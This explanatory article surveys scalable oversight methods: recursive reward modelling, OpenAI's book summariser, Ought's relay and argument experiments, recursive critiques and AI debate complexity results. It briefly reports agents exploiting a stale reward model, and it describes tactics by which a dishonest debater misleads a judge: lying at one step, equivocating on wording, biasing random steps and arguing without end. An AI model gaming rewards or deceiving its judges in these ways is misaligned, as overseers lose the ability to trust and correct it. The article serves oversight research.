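The number of judgements depends on how many helpers need separate training. Suppose each agent takes r judgements to train. The novel-writing agent had four helpers, for plot, grammar, characters and prose, so training all five agents separately takes 5r judgements. If each helper's work were also hard enough to need four helpers, there would be 21 agents in three levels and 341 in five. A tree of humans grows by the same formula, so training takes r times as many judgements as that tree needs for one answer. If a single model does every helper's job at its level, five levels need only five agents. With r = 5,000, that is 25,000 judgements instead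 of 1.7 million.

Leike and colleagues' setup is closer to the version that needs fewer judgements. It has one agent per step, but they say the agents could share parameters or even be copies of a single agent. Sharing a model doesn't by itself reduce the number of judgements. If feedback on plot summaries doesn't help the model check grammar, people still have to give feedback on both, and the total grows with the number of different jobs. The total falls only if skills carry over from one job to another, or if the same job turns up in many places. For example, a grammar checker trained for novels could also help people evaluate research papers.

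People have to supply the r judgements throughout training rather than in one batch. Leike and colleagues cite experiments in which agents learned to exploit a reward model once it stopped receiving new feedback. In one Atari game, the agent's rating kept rising while its real score collapsed. They also think training all the agents together may work better than training them one after another. The helpers' reports would then keep changing, much like X's answers do for H', so people would have to keep judging at every level.

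Leike and colleagues say that human feedback becomes "increasingly leveraged" at each step, because people do a shrinking share of the evaluation. They compare this to a company in which managers evaluate the people who report to them, with a human user giving instructions or feedback at every rank. The total number of human judgements doesn't shrink, however. If the work of evaluation grew tenfold with each step and people gave r judgements each time, their share would fall to a tenth of its previous value at every step while their total rose by r. Each judgement also affects more of the final result, so a mistake could do more damage. Leike and colleagues leave open whether a narrow agent's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next agent. They suggest that developers could limit this by using several agents for the same job or training some to look for mistakes.

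This works only if each helper's task is simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps to evaluate. The helpers for the novel meet this condition because each deals with one aspect of the book and writes much less text, and most educated people could do that work. If checking the plot were as hard as judging the whole novel, another level would add r judgements and leave people with an evaluation they still couldn't do.

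This condition rests on the assumption that work is easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

There is some evidence that the first steps work. BlueDot Impact's *What is recursive reward modelling* cites a 2022 OpenAI study in which AI assistance helped people find more errors in summaries. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) found that criticising a critique was easier than writing one, and that the same held for critiques of those critiques, in experiments with people, AI systems and both together. This supports the idea that evaluation can get easier from one level to the next, although every critique in such a chain concerns the same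 piece of work, while the novel's helpers each take a different part. Neither result shows how many judgements it takes to train a whole series of helpers. OpenAI came closer to measuring that when it had people help train a model to summarise entire books.

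## What has recursive evaluation cost when real people did it?

OpenAI timed the people who worked on its book-summarising project, which left an unusually clear record of their effort. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. They describe the method as a form of both iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, because the model's summaries of short passages help people judge its summaries of longer stretches.

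A program cuts each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens (roughly 450 words) each, and the model summarises every passage. The program joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group, producing about 20 new summaries. The model then summarises those in groups of up to eight, and finally summarises the results. A typical tree therefore has four levels, with about 200 summaries at the bottom, 20 above them, perhaps three above those and one at the top, for a total of about 224.

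Choosing subquestions is half of H's job in iterated amplification, but here the program does all the splitting. People provide demonstrations and comparisons, each of which is one human judgement. In a demonstration, a labeller reads the text at one node and writes a summary for the model to imitate. In a comparison, the labeller reads the text and picks the better of two summaries by the model, and the reward model learns from these choices.

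### One book, with a person at every node

| Job | Time |
|---|---|
| Read the passage at a leaf | 2.5 minutes |
| Write a summary of it | 4 minutes |
| Compare two summaries of it | 1.5 minutes |
| Read a whole book | over 12 hours |
| Write a summary of the book | over 1 hour |

Reading and summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as a typical small task. Wu and colleagues calculate that in the time needed for 100,000 small labels, people could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books. The number could be much lower, because leaf comparisons were quicker than the typical task. If all 100,000 labels had been leaf comparisons at two minutes each, the total time would have been enough for only about 250 books.

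Splitting up a book makes the work longer by itself, so this saving doesn't come from splitting alone. Suppose people wrote the summary at every node of one book. A leaf takes 6.5 minutes, including the reading, so 200 leaves take nearly 22 hours. Demonstrations across the tree generally took 10 to 15 minutes, and at 10 minutes each the 24 nodes above the leaves add 4 hours. By this rough estimate, people would need at least 25 hours to complete the tree, about twice as long as one person takes to read the book and summarise it.

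Most of the extra time goes into writing. Someone who reads the whole book keeps the early chapters in mind, while the people in the tree have to summarize each passage for somebody else. Writing those 200 short summaries takes over 13 hours. Having a model write them and people only compare two versions at each leaf wouldn't help much, because reading and comparing would take four minutes a leaf, or over 13 hours for the bottom level alone.

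People doing the summarising would also struggle to make up for this by all working at once. Each passage comes with summaries of the passages before it, because a scene from the middle of a novel may make no sense on its own. Someone summarising page 200 would have to wait for others to summarise the earlier pages.

OpenAI saved time by training a model on human judgements from a sample of nodes. With a person at every node, 100,000 judgements would cover only about 450 books, but the trained model can be run on any number of books without further human judgements.

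The model also made it affordable to sample nodes near the top. Before anyone can judge a summary of the whole book, a person or a model has to write the summaries below it. Wu and colleagues considered it "prohibitively expensive" to have people write those, so they used the best model they had at the time. A labeller could then judge a summary of a whole book in minutes without reading the book.

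### Which judgements were worth buying

Comparing two summaries is quicker than writing one, but the labeller has to read the passage either way. With reading included, a single comparison takes 4 minutes and writing a summary takes 6.5. OpenAI therefore usually had labellers compare three summaries of the same passage, two at a time. This spread the reading over three comparisons and cut the average to 1.8 minutes each, less than a third of the time needed to write a summary.

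The three judgements overlap a little, because a labeller who prefers summary A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Three unrelated yes-or-no answers could carry three bits of information, but three summaries can be ranked in only six ways, so the three comparisons carry at most log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A demonstration contains far more information, potentially thousands of bits.

Once the model had learned the basics, comparisons were a better use of human time than more demonstrations. Wu and colleagues tested this on leaf tasks with a smaller version of the model. A mixture of 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as many labels, the mixture was clearly better than demonstrations alone, and it took less human time.

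The other saving came from choosing which nodes to label. Labellers began with the opening passages of books, since nobody could usefully judge a higher summary until the ones below it were readable. They then moved to the "first subtree", the opening 10 to 13 passages and the one summary above them. This covers about a dozen of the tree's 224 nodes and only the lower two of its four levels. A model trained only on this subtree produced whole-book summaries about as good as those of models trained on the full tree.

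Under the m × L estimate, four levels would need twice as many training judgements as two, but here the upper two levels needed none of their own. Wu and colleagues point out that all the tasks in the tree are almost the same, since the model always shortens a text, whether a page of the novel or a string of summaries. Skills learned at the lower levels could therefore carry over to the upper ones, as with Zhang and Parkes's addition problems.

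A less encouraging reading of the same result is that judgements at the upper levels would have been valuable, but the training failed to use them. The last large model that OpenAI trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues couldn't say why. They suggest several possible causes, including too little tuning and too little practice at the leaves, and they don't rule out a bug. They also found that labellers agreed with each other less when working from less coherent summaries. An hour of judging near the top may therefore have taught the model less than an hour at the bottom, at least until the lower summaries improved.

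They also regretted making the leaves so large. The reward model had done better in an earlier OpenAI project on much shorter texts, and they thought smaller passages would have brought signs of progress sooner. Halving the length of the passages would roughly double the number of leaves in every book. That would add about 200 judgements per book if people did the whole tree, but training a model on a sample of the tasks would not necessarily require more human judgements.

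### What the labellers couldn't see

The summaries were mostly poor. Labellers who had read the books gave a score of 6 out of 7 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries, and a score of 5 to just over 15%. A few were as good as human-written summaries, but the average was far worse. Many read like lists of events, and the model often confused the characters.

Whole-book summaries scored much lower than the summaries at individual nodes, because mistakes built up on the way to the root. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he was proposing marriage. A labeller one level up would see the marriage proposal in the text they were given and have no reason to mark down a summary that repeated it.

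This was because OpenAI asked labellers to judge each summary only against the text directly below it. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries by the model. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge summaries against the book itself, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original when something looked wrong. They decided against it partly because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time and partly because it would have made the labellers' job harder. Some of the time saved per judgement therefore came from not checking summaries against the book.

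Better checking wouldn't fix everything. In a mystery, a detail on page 30 may become important only on page 300, after the summary of page 30 has left it out. Resentment between two characters may build through details that are each too small for a chapter summary. Every labeller could then approve the summary in front of them, and the final summary of the whole book would still lack its main theme.

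A small test by Wu and colleagues gives some idea of how much summaries lose. Of 100 questions about books and films, ordinary top-level summaries fully answered 10. When they ran the tree again for each question, telling the model at every node what to look for, it answered 29. This takes no extra human judgements, but the model has to go through the whole book again for each question.

OpenAI tested the quality of the summaries by having people read whole books, which the method was designed to avoid. It chose 40 popular books from 2020, and two people read each one, wrote a summary and rated the model's attempts. The reading and writing alone took 13 hours per person per book, or over 1,000 hours in total, enough time for about 30,000 comparisons at the leaves. The timings don't include the labellers' fairly extensive training or the detailed feedback that a second person often gave on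 their work.

The tree does make some mistakes easier to find. If the top summary contains a surprising fact, a person can trace it through the lower summaries to the original passage in a few minutes rather than 12 hours. But this doesn't help them find an important event that the model left out at the first level, because it won't appear in the higher summaries either.

### Ought's trees and relays

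In the book project, a model did most of the work and people judged samples of it. Ought had earlier tried a more labour-intensive arrangement in which people did all of the work. In late 2018, it held seven one-hour online sessions in which 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations broke questions down for one another, which took about 50 hours of their time in total (Ought, 2018). Experiments with Relay, an app in which people take turns working in a single shared document, took about the same amount of time. Ought described the experiments as exploratory and drew no conclusion about whether either approach could solve hard problems reliably.

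*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes how, from September to November 2018, players each spent ten minutes on a programming problem before handing their notes and code to someone new. They solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole ten-minute turn reading, which added nothing to the solution. The player got furthest when an earlier person had left a small, separate job that required no understanding of the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One of the organisers thought there was little to conclude from the experiment, because the failures could have been due to the problems, the teams or the software.

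In March 2019, Ought stopped having people split up tasks and had them split up the evaluation of answers instead. According to *What we do and why* (2019), one reason was that answering any interesting question took an extremely large tree of subtasks. In the new experiments, a judge decided which of two experts was describing a music review honestly. Both experts had read the review, but one was trying to mislead the judge, who could read only 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to another judge, who chose between the experts' answers in the same way.

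These trees also became unmanageable. One extreme case ran for more than two months without reaching an answer. By then it had 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. One judgement per question, including the first, would have required only 43 judgements. The assignments presumably include the experts' turns as well as the judges', but counting the nodes would still badly underestimate the work.

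Ought responded by changing the rules so that the two experts had to choose one path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else, which sharply cuts the number of judgements. It also planned to give the same question to several people and let them vote, because even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text. Voting multiplies the number of judgements. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this kind of evaluation worked reliably.

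### Thirty-two judgements for one claim

Ought then tried something simpler, using arguments that experts had written in advance. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with subclaims that each had their own quotations. A second expert added quotations as counterevidence. Judges saw one step of the argument at a time and estimated how likely that step's claim or subclaim was to be true. If the judges rejected any step, the whole claim counted as false.

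| What the argument contained | Steps per claim | Human judgements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1 | 826 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 1 | 344 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 4.2 on average | 1,552 | 69% |

About seven people judged each step of the arguments with evidence, so a claim with subclaims took about 32 judgements, while a claim supported directly by quotations took 7. Ought got 34 of 49 claims right with the extra layer of subclaims, compared with 33 of 51 without it. It said the results didn't show whether the extra layer made a real difference.

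Even these accuracy figures are generous, because Ought chose a rule for each kind of argument after seeing the data. It needed rules to combine judges' estimates, which varied widely for the same step. For arguments with subclaims, the best rule was roughly to reject a step whenever the most sceptical judge thought it less than 23% likely to hold. Three other rules gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%, while guessing would get about half the claims right.

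One false claim was that a film was about "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation. In other cases, the argument lacked the evidence it needed. The second expert could only quote from the review and couldn't say that something was missing. This was a factor in eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted under the rule Ought used to study mistakes.

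A person could read one of these reviews in a few minutes, so nobody would use 32 judgements to check a claim about it. Ought kept the texts short so that experts could establish the right answers, and to imitate a much larger task, it didn't let the judges read them. The experiment therefore tested whether people can judge an argument piece by piece, and had little to do with saving time. The results were mixed, although judges found a very weak step more often in arguments for false claims than in arguments for true ones. Ought hoped larger trees would do better, but it ended this line of work at the end of 2019, according to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*. It went on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

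### Judging other people's judgements

Ought's judges each saw a different piece of an argument, but in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, people at every stage saw the same exam question. The researchers recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators. Some answered a question. Others read two of those answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the third stage, a person read two answers and two critiques before answering. There were five tests, each with 64 multiple-choice questions.

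| Test | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49%, 18.4 min | 58%, 17.0 min | 61%, 15.8 min | 56% | 61% |
| School mathematics | 66%, 14.6 min | 83%, 14.6 min | 91%, 15.5 min | 82% | 87% |
| Chinese reading | 72%, 17.8 min | 79%, 13.9 min | 84%, 10.3 min | 80% | 84% |
| Visual puzzles | 65%, 16.7 min | 75%, 16.0 min | 80%, 15.0 min | 78% | 77% |
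| Civil service exam | 70%, 16.3 min | 84%, 15.5 min | 86%, 12.6 min | 84% | 85% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, and on four of the tests the third stage was also the quickest. But each time covers only one person's work at that stage. The third stage, a critique of critiques, first needs two answers and two critiques, so it takes five human judgements in total. For a mathematics question, these take about 74 minutes, compared with 15 for a single answer.

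The last two columns of the table allow for this by showing the results when people spend about the same total effort on answers or critiques and then take a vote. Critiques of critiques beat a vote among answers on all five tests. Their advantage over a vote among critiques is much smaller, at about four percentage points in mathematics, less than three on the visual puzzles and about one or less on the others. One question is worth about 1.6 points, so on most of the tests the extra stage gained less than two questions. People clearly benefit from seeing earlier attempts, but the benefit of arranging critiques in a tree is less clear.

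The researchers added a fourth stage for two of the tests. It took seven judgements per question and raised accuracy from 61% to 67% in English and from 91% to 94% in mathematics. Voting among the third-stage answers took about the same effort and reached 63% in English and 91% in mathematics.

Fewer human judgements are needed if a model does the earlier stages. In a second experiment, the same people tried questions that were too hard for most of them, with help from two versions of the language model Qwen2.5. On the mathematics questions, people working alone got 44% right and took 23 minutes. When they read two answers and two critiques by the larger model, they got 70% right in 21 minutes. This required one human judgement per question instead of five. They also did better than the model's own critiques of critiques, which were right 64% of the time.

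Another round of critiques by the model didn't help. Accuracy in mathematics fell to 66% with the larger model and from 56% to 55% with the smaller one. In English with the smaller model, it fell from 67% to 64%, slightly below the model's accuracy without a person. These are small differences on small tests, but they don't support the idea that people can keep getting better answers by adding levels of AI critique.

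### Asking people before the work begins

People can also give their judgements before a model starts work, when a misunderstanding is easier to correct. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) consider a person without technical training who wants an AI to build a website. The person might ask for a recipe-sharing site but be unable to write a full specification or check the finished code. A model breaks the request into a tree of smaller decisions, such as how to display the recipes, and asks about each leaf in turn. The person chooses or ranks options, or answers that they don't know or don't care. The model revises the rest of the tree after each leaf and finally writes a specification.

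Nearly all the users in the main experiments were simulated. The language model DeepSeek-R1 played a non-expert in 37 test cases, using a detailed description of the website it was supposed to want. Another model then scored how many of the requirements in that description appeared in the specification. The headline improvement of 54% comes from these simulated conversations, with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the specifications. The tree raised the share of requirements met from 36% with an ordinary conversation to 55%. The ordinary conversation was a weak baseline, though, since Gemini's coding tool met 46% without asking the user anything. With GPT-5, the tree raised the share from 50% to 67%, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 57% to 62%.

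Zhou and colleagues hired only one real person, a non-expert, to work through 10 cases with GPT-5. As with the simulated users, the specifications matched the intended website better as the person answered more questions. The person also said that the system allowed detailed control. The result is encouraging, but a test with one person can't show how much users differ or how many questions most of them would tolerate.

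The simulation is also a rough substitute for people. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on 272 unfinished conversations. Human annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 matched the answers they agreed on 68% of the time.

The book model needed people only during training, but this scheme needs a new set of answers for every website, because only the user knows what they want. The number of judgements per website therefore grows with the number of decisions in the tree. Zhou and colleagues reduced it by training the model to avoid questions that users didn't care about. The trained model asked fewer questions and produced better specifications, but the users in that training were simulated too.

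## Why can a debate be settled by one small check?

Ought kept its music-review trees manageable by limiting the experts to a single path, and debate follows a single path from the start. Irving and colleagues explain why this might work using a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge may prefer Bali at first because it sounds warmer. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she concedes and Bob wins.

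A complete case for Bali would have to cover the beaches, the weather in Alaska, every other destination and every possible reply on each of these points. None of this came up because Alice had one turn to object and chose the passport. If she is a strong debater, she chose the objection most likely to win, so her others would presumably have failed too. The answer still depends on the whole tree of arguments, but one path chosen by strong debaters is evidence about the rest of the tree.

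This inference fails when a debater is weak. If Bali's airport were closed and Alice didn't know, the judge would pick Bali and be unable to notice the mistake. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they say only experiments can show whether this holds for a given kind of question.

The rules also have to keep the debate on one path. If Alice had answered Bob's first statement with "Wait, no… Hawaii!", she should have lost, because Bali was already enough to defeat Alaska. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, even if the others still stand. In competitive debate, by contrast, debaters lose marks for every point they leave unanswered, which pushes them to cover the whole tree. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may find their rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving argument and one misleading one, and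 Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge may still want to side with Bob.

The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge should not stop it just because they feel sure of the answer, since they could have felt sure of Bali after two statements and then of Alaska after three.

A debate can also handle a question that splits into many parts. Suppose there are 1,024 possible destinations and a person can compare two at a time. Finding the best one by knockout tournament would take people 1,023 comparisons over ten rounds. In a debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if there is one, and the judge makes one comparison. Irving and colleagues note that iterated amplification would need more levels as the list grew, while the debate would still need only two statements.

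One experiment tested a small version of the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the picture, but the judge, a small neural network, could not. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

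Much of this gain came from making the dishonest program name its digit at the start. When it could win with any wrong digit, the six-pixel result fell to 74.4% and the four-pixel result to 59.7%, because the program could switch to whichever wrong digit best fit the pixels the judge had already seen. The experiment also favoured the honest program because neither program could lie about a pixel.

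### A million numbers and one test

The holiday debate relies on a person's opinion at the end, so it is hard to say exactly why it should work. Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers is easier to follow to the end. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 2^20 (1,048,576). The answer is 82,025, according to *Number of primes <= 2^n* in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Alice claims there are 82,026.

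She must also say how many of these primes are in the lower half of the range, and the judge gets her count for the upper half by subtraction. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635. Since these add up to 82,025, Alice cannot give both of them and keep her total. At least one of her halves has to be wrong, and Bob picks it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. If she keeps the extra prime in the lower half for as long as she can, the debate might go like this:

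| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1,048,576 | 82,026 | 82,025 |
| 1 | 1 to 524,288 | 43,391 | 43,390 |
| 2 | 1 to 262,144 | 23,001 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 16 | 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 17 | 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 18 | 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 19 | 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

After 20 rounds, Alice is claiming that 9 is prime. The judge notices that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. Hiding the extra prime elsewhere would only have changed which number the debate ended on. If she had told the truth throughout, the debate would have ended on a number she was right about, whichever halves Bob picked.

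A tree of people who halved the range in the same way would need 2,097,151 judgements, about half of them to test single numbers. The debate needs only one test and some subtraction that a computer can do. To test a number near the top of the range, the judge could divide it by each of the 172 primes up to 1,024. If the rules require whoever says a number isn't prime to name a factor, one division is enough.

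Doubling the range adds only one round. For numbers up to 2^200, the debate would last 200 rounds and the judge would test one number of at most 61 digits. But the debaters would have to know the counts, and the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10^30 steps, far more than any computer could manage. If Bob couldn't work out which half was wrong, he would have to guess. Even with numbers up to 2^20, he would then find Alice's one false prime only about once in a million debates.

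Alice could also exploit loose wording. Suppose she says there are five primes up to 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four, but she has counted 5 twice. If Bob challenges the first half, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each list looks right by itself. To catch her, Bob has to make her say whether "between" includes the end points before she knows which half he will challenge.

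Halving works for long processes as well as for large collections. If Alice claims to know the state of a simulation after a million steps, she also has to give its state after half a million, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this within that half, and after twenty rounds they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues point out that this fails if the simulation involves chance, a problem they leave open. Alice could choose an outcome slightly in her favour at every step, so that each step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely.

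### What a debate could settle in principle

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to work out which problems a debate could settle. They replace the human judge with a program, H, whose running time is polynomial in the length of the question. They put no limit on what the debaters can compute.

Without debaters, H can settle only questions that it can answer quickly by itself. If Alice may make one statement, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, H may not be able to find the factors of a large number, but it can multiply two factors that Alice supplies. If Bob may reply, H can settle questions such as whether Alice's plan is better than every alternative, because Bob will name a better plan if there is one. Each further statement may bring harder questions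 within reach. For a question q, Alice wins with best play if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she can answer with a statement x₂, and so on, until H rules in her favour.

If the number of statements can also grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the primes up to 2^200 is in PSPACE, because a computer could test one number after another and store only the current number and a running total. This would take very little memory but an impractical amount of time. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which best play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

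Debates of this length cannot go beyond PSPACE either. To find out who wins with best play, a computer can try every possible debate one at a time and reuse the same memory for each. A debate of 100 one-bit statements can go 2^100 ways, but the computer only has to store the one it is trying and a few notes about each turn. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits this result to work that Chandra and Stockmeyer published in 1976.

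PSPACE is also the class of problems that HCH can solve when people exchange only short messages. Irving and colleagues relate debate to the definition of PSPACE as the problems that a game of polynomial length can settle, and amplification to an equivalent definition that uses a tree of polynomial depth. In theory, then, debate can answer the same questions as a vast tree of people, but with a single judge.

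Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because no real AI system could solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that the judge's limits need not hold the debaters back, provided the judge is as reliable as H. They give an example that should make readers doubt that people are this reliable. Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that its first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge knows none of the mathematics, so the debaters narrow their disagreement to one logical step, but that step is still full of words the judge has never seen.

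A careful person might still be able to check that step. If Alice accepts three statements and rejects a fourth that plainly follows from them, she is wrong, whatever the words mean. She also cannot move on to another lemma, because she said this was the first mistake. But Irving and colleagues don't know whether people would judge such steps well or whether a debater could slip in a flaw that sounds logical.

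The theorem also assumes that the debate ends, as Alice's did when she ran out of numbers to split. Arguments about holidays or policy have no such stopping point. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online essay, warns that if a dishonest debater can argue forever, a human judge cannot tell whether training has produced honest or dishonest debaters. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If judges are still changing their minds with every new statement at the end, the debate isn't working.

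### How much of the debate must the judge read?

In Irving and colleagues' theorem, the judge reads every statement. A debate of polynomial length could contain millions of statements, too many for a person to read even if the final decision were easy. Irving and colleagues mention a judge who can follow only three statements at a time out of 100, much as a beginner can check that each move in a board game is legal without understanding the game. They say that this limit doesn't weaken the theorem, but that people who have it might make more mistakes.

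Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. The debaters and the judge all know a function f that takes n bits and returns 0 or 1. One debater argues that the answer for a given input is 0, and the other argues that it is 1. They write their arguments as bits. The judge then reads bits of the debate and the input one at a time, choosing each one based on those already read. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge can read under rules that always allow an honest debater to win. The debate itself can be any length.

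Their main tool is cross-examination, in which Alice writes out her whole argument and Bob points to one step. The name comes from an earlier rule that, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, let a debater erase the opponent's memory of the current debate and ask whether some statement was true. A liar can't tailor the answer to the debate so far, because the questioned copy hasn't seen it. Bob could use this rule to ask what Alice means by "between". The rule also lets debate in theory go beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose written solutions are exponentially long.

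Writing everything down in advance commits Alice in the same way. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes both methods and notes that developers can get an independent answer from a language model by removing the earlier messages and asking again.

### A proof with four gates

To measure a computation, Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw it as a circuit of gates. Each gate takes two bits and gives out one. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. The number of gates is the circuit's size. Their main bound, with logarithms to base 2, is

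DQC(f) ≤ log(size) + 3

A committee vote shows how the proof works. Three members, a, b and c, each vote yes (1) or no (0), and the question is whether the majority voted yes. Four gates are enough to work this out:

| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a AND b | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | a OR b | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | c AND gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (the answer) | gate 1 OR gate 3 | 1 | 0 |

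Suppose a and c voted yes and b voted no. The right answer is yes, but Alice wants the judge to say no. She has to write down a value for every gate, ending with a 0 at gate 4. In the table, she lies at gate 3. Bob writes "gate 3". The judge looks up Alice's value for that gate (0) and its two inputs, which are c's vote (1) and her value for gate 2 (1). Since 1 AND 1 is 1, Alice's value for gate 3 is wrong and Bob wins.

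Alice could have written 0 for gate 2 instead. Gates 3 and 4 would then have followed correctly from the gates before them, but gate 2 would have been wrong, since a voted yes. She can only move the mistake, because if every gate followed from its inputs, every value would be correct, including the last one, which would be 1. Bob could then point to that 1. If the majority had voted no, Alice could have filled in every gate truthfully, and Bob would have had nothing to point to.

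The same argument works for a circuit of any size. The judge needs log(size) bits to read which gate Bob chose, one more for Alice's value at that gate and two for its inputs. For the committee, this makes five bits, which is more than the three it would take to read the votes. The method saves reading only when the computation is large:

| Gates | Bits that say where to look | Bits checked there | Total |
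|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 1 million | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| 1 million million | 40 | 3 | 43 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a bound that depends on depth, which is the number of gates on the longest route from an input to the answer. Here Alice doesn't write out the circuit. She and Bob start from the answer and walk back together. At an AND gate that Alice says is 0, she points to an input that she says is also 0. At an OR gate that Bob says is 1, he points to an input that he says is 1. Eventually they reach one bit of the original input, and the judge looks at it. The judge reads one bit for each step and one at the end, so

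DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1

This proof formalizes the single path from the holiday debate. It works well for shallow circuits. If about a million gates form a balanced tree, the depth is 20 and the judge reads 21 bits, two fewer than with cross-examination. If the same gates form a chain, where each gate depends on the one before, the depth and the bound both rise to about a million. Cross-examination still needs only 23 bits because Bob can point straight to the faulty gate, but it requires Alice to write out a million values instead of making a few choices along the way.

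### Why the judge cannot read much less

There is also a lower limit on how much the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge has to read more than log n bits. A judge who reads one bit can look in only one place. A judge who reads two bits looks in one place and then, depending on what is there, in one of two others, which makes three possible places. With ℓ bits there are at most 2^ℓ − 1 possible places. These must include all n input bits, because if the judge could never look at some bit, changing it would never change the verdict, even when it should change the answer. So 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n, which means ℓ must be more than log n.

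In any one debate, the judge looks at very few of the input bits. But the debaters have to be able to send the judge to any bit, since any of them might be the one that matters. For a million input bits, the judge therefore needs at least 20 queries, because 19 could lead to only 524,287 possible places.

Cross-examination takes more queries as the circuit grows. A circuit that uses a million input bits needs at least 999,999 gates, so cross-examining it takes at least about 23 queries. A circuit with a trillion gates takes 43. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem, but 20 is the minimum for such an input, and their method generally needs more.

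For harder problems, a circuit that solved the problem directly might be impossibly large, but debate lets a much smaller circuit, the judge's, decide who won. In the prime example, the judge only has to follow the counts and test one number. After the ordinary debate, Alice can write out every step of the judge's reasoning, and Bob can point to one of those steps. If the original judge's reasoning takes m gates, the new judge reads log m + 3 bits. When m is a polynomial in n, this is at most a fixed multiple of log n. With a million input bits and an original judge whose reasoning takes n³ gates, the new judge would need to read at most 63 bits.

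Using this method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

The left side means PSPACE, except that the computer also gets a hint of polynomial length, which must be the same for all inputs of a given length. The right side means all functions that a debate can settle with the judge reading at most a constant multiple of log n bits. So every problem that a debate of polynomial length can settle can also be settled by a debate in which the judge reads only that many bits.

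Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the converse by counting places again. If a judge reads a·log n bits, for some constant a, there are fewer than n^a places the judge could ever look. The debaters can leave out any round the judge could never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The hint sheet can then list where the judge looks after each possible sequence of answers.

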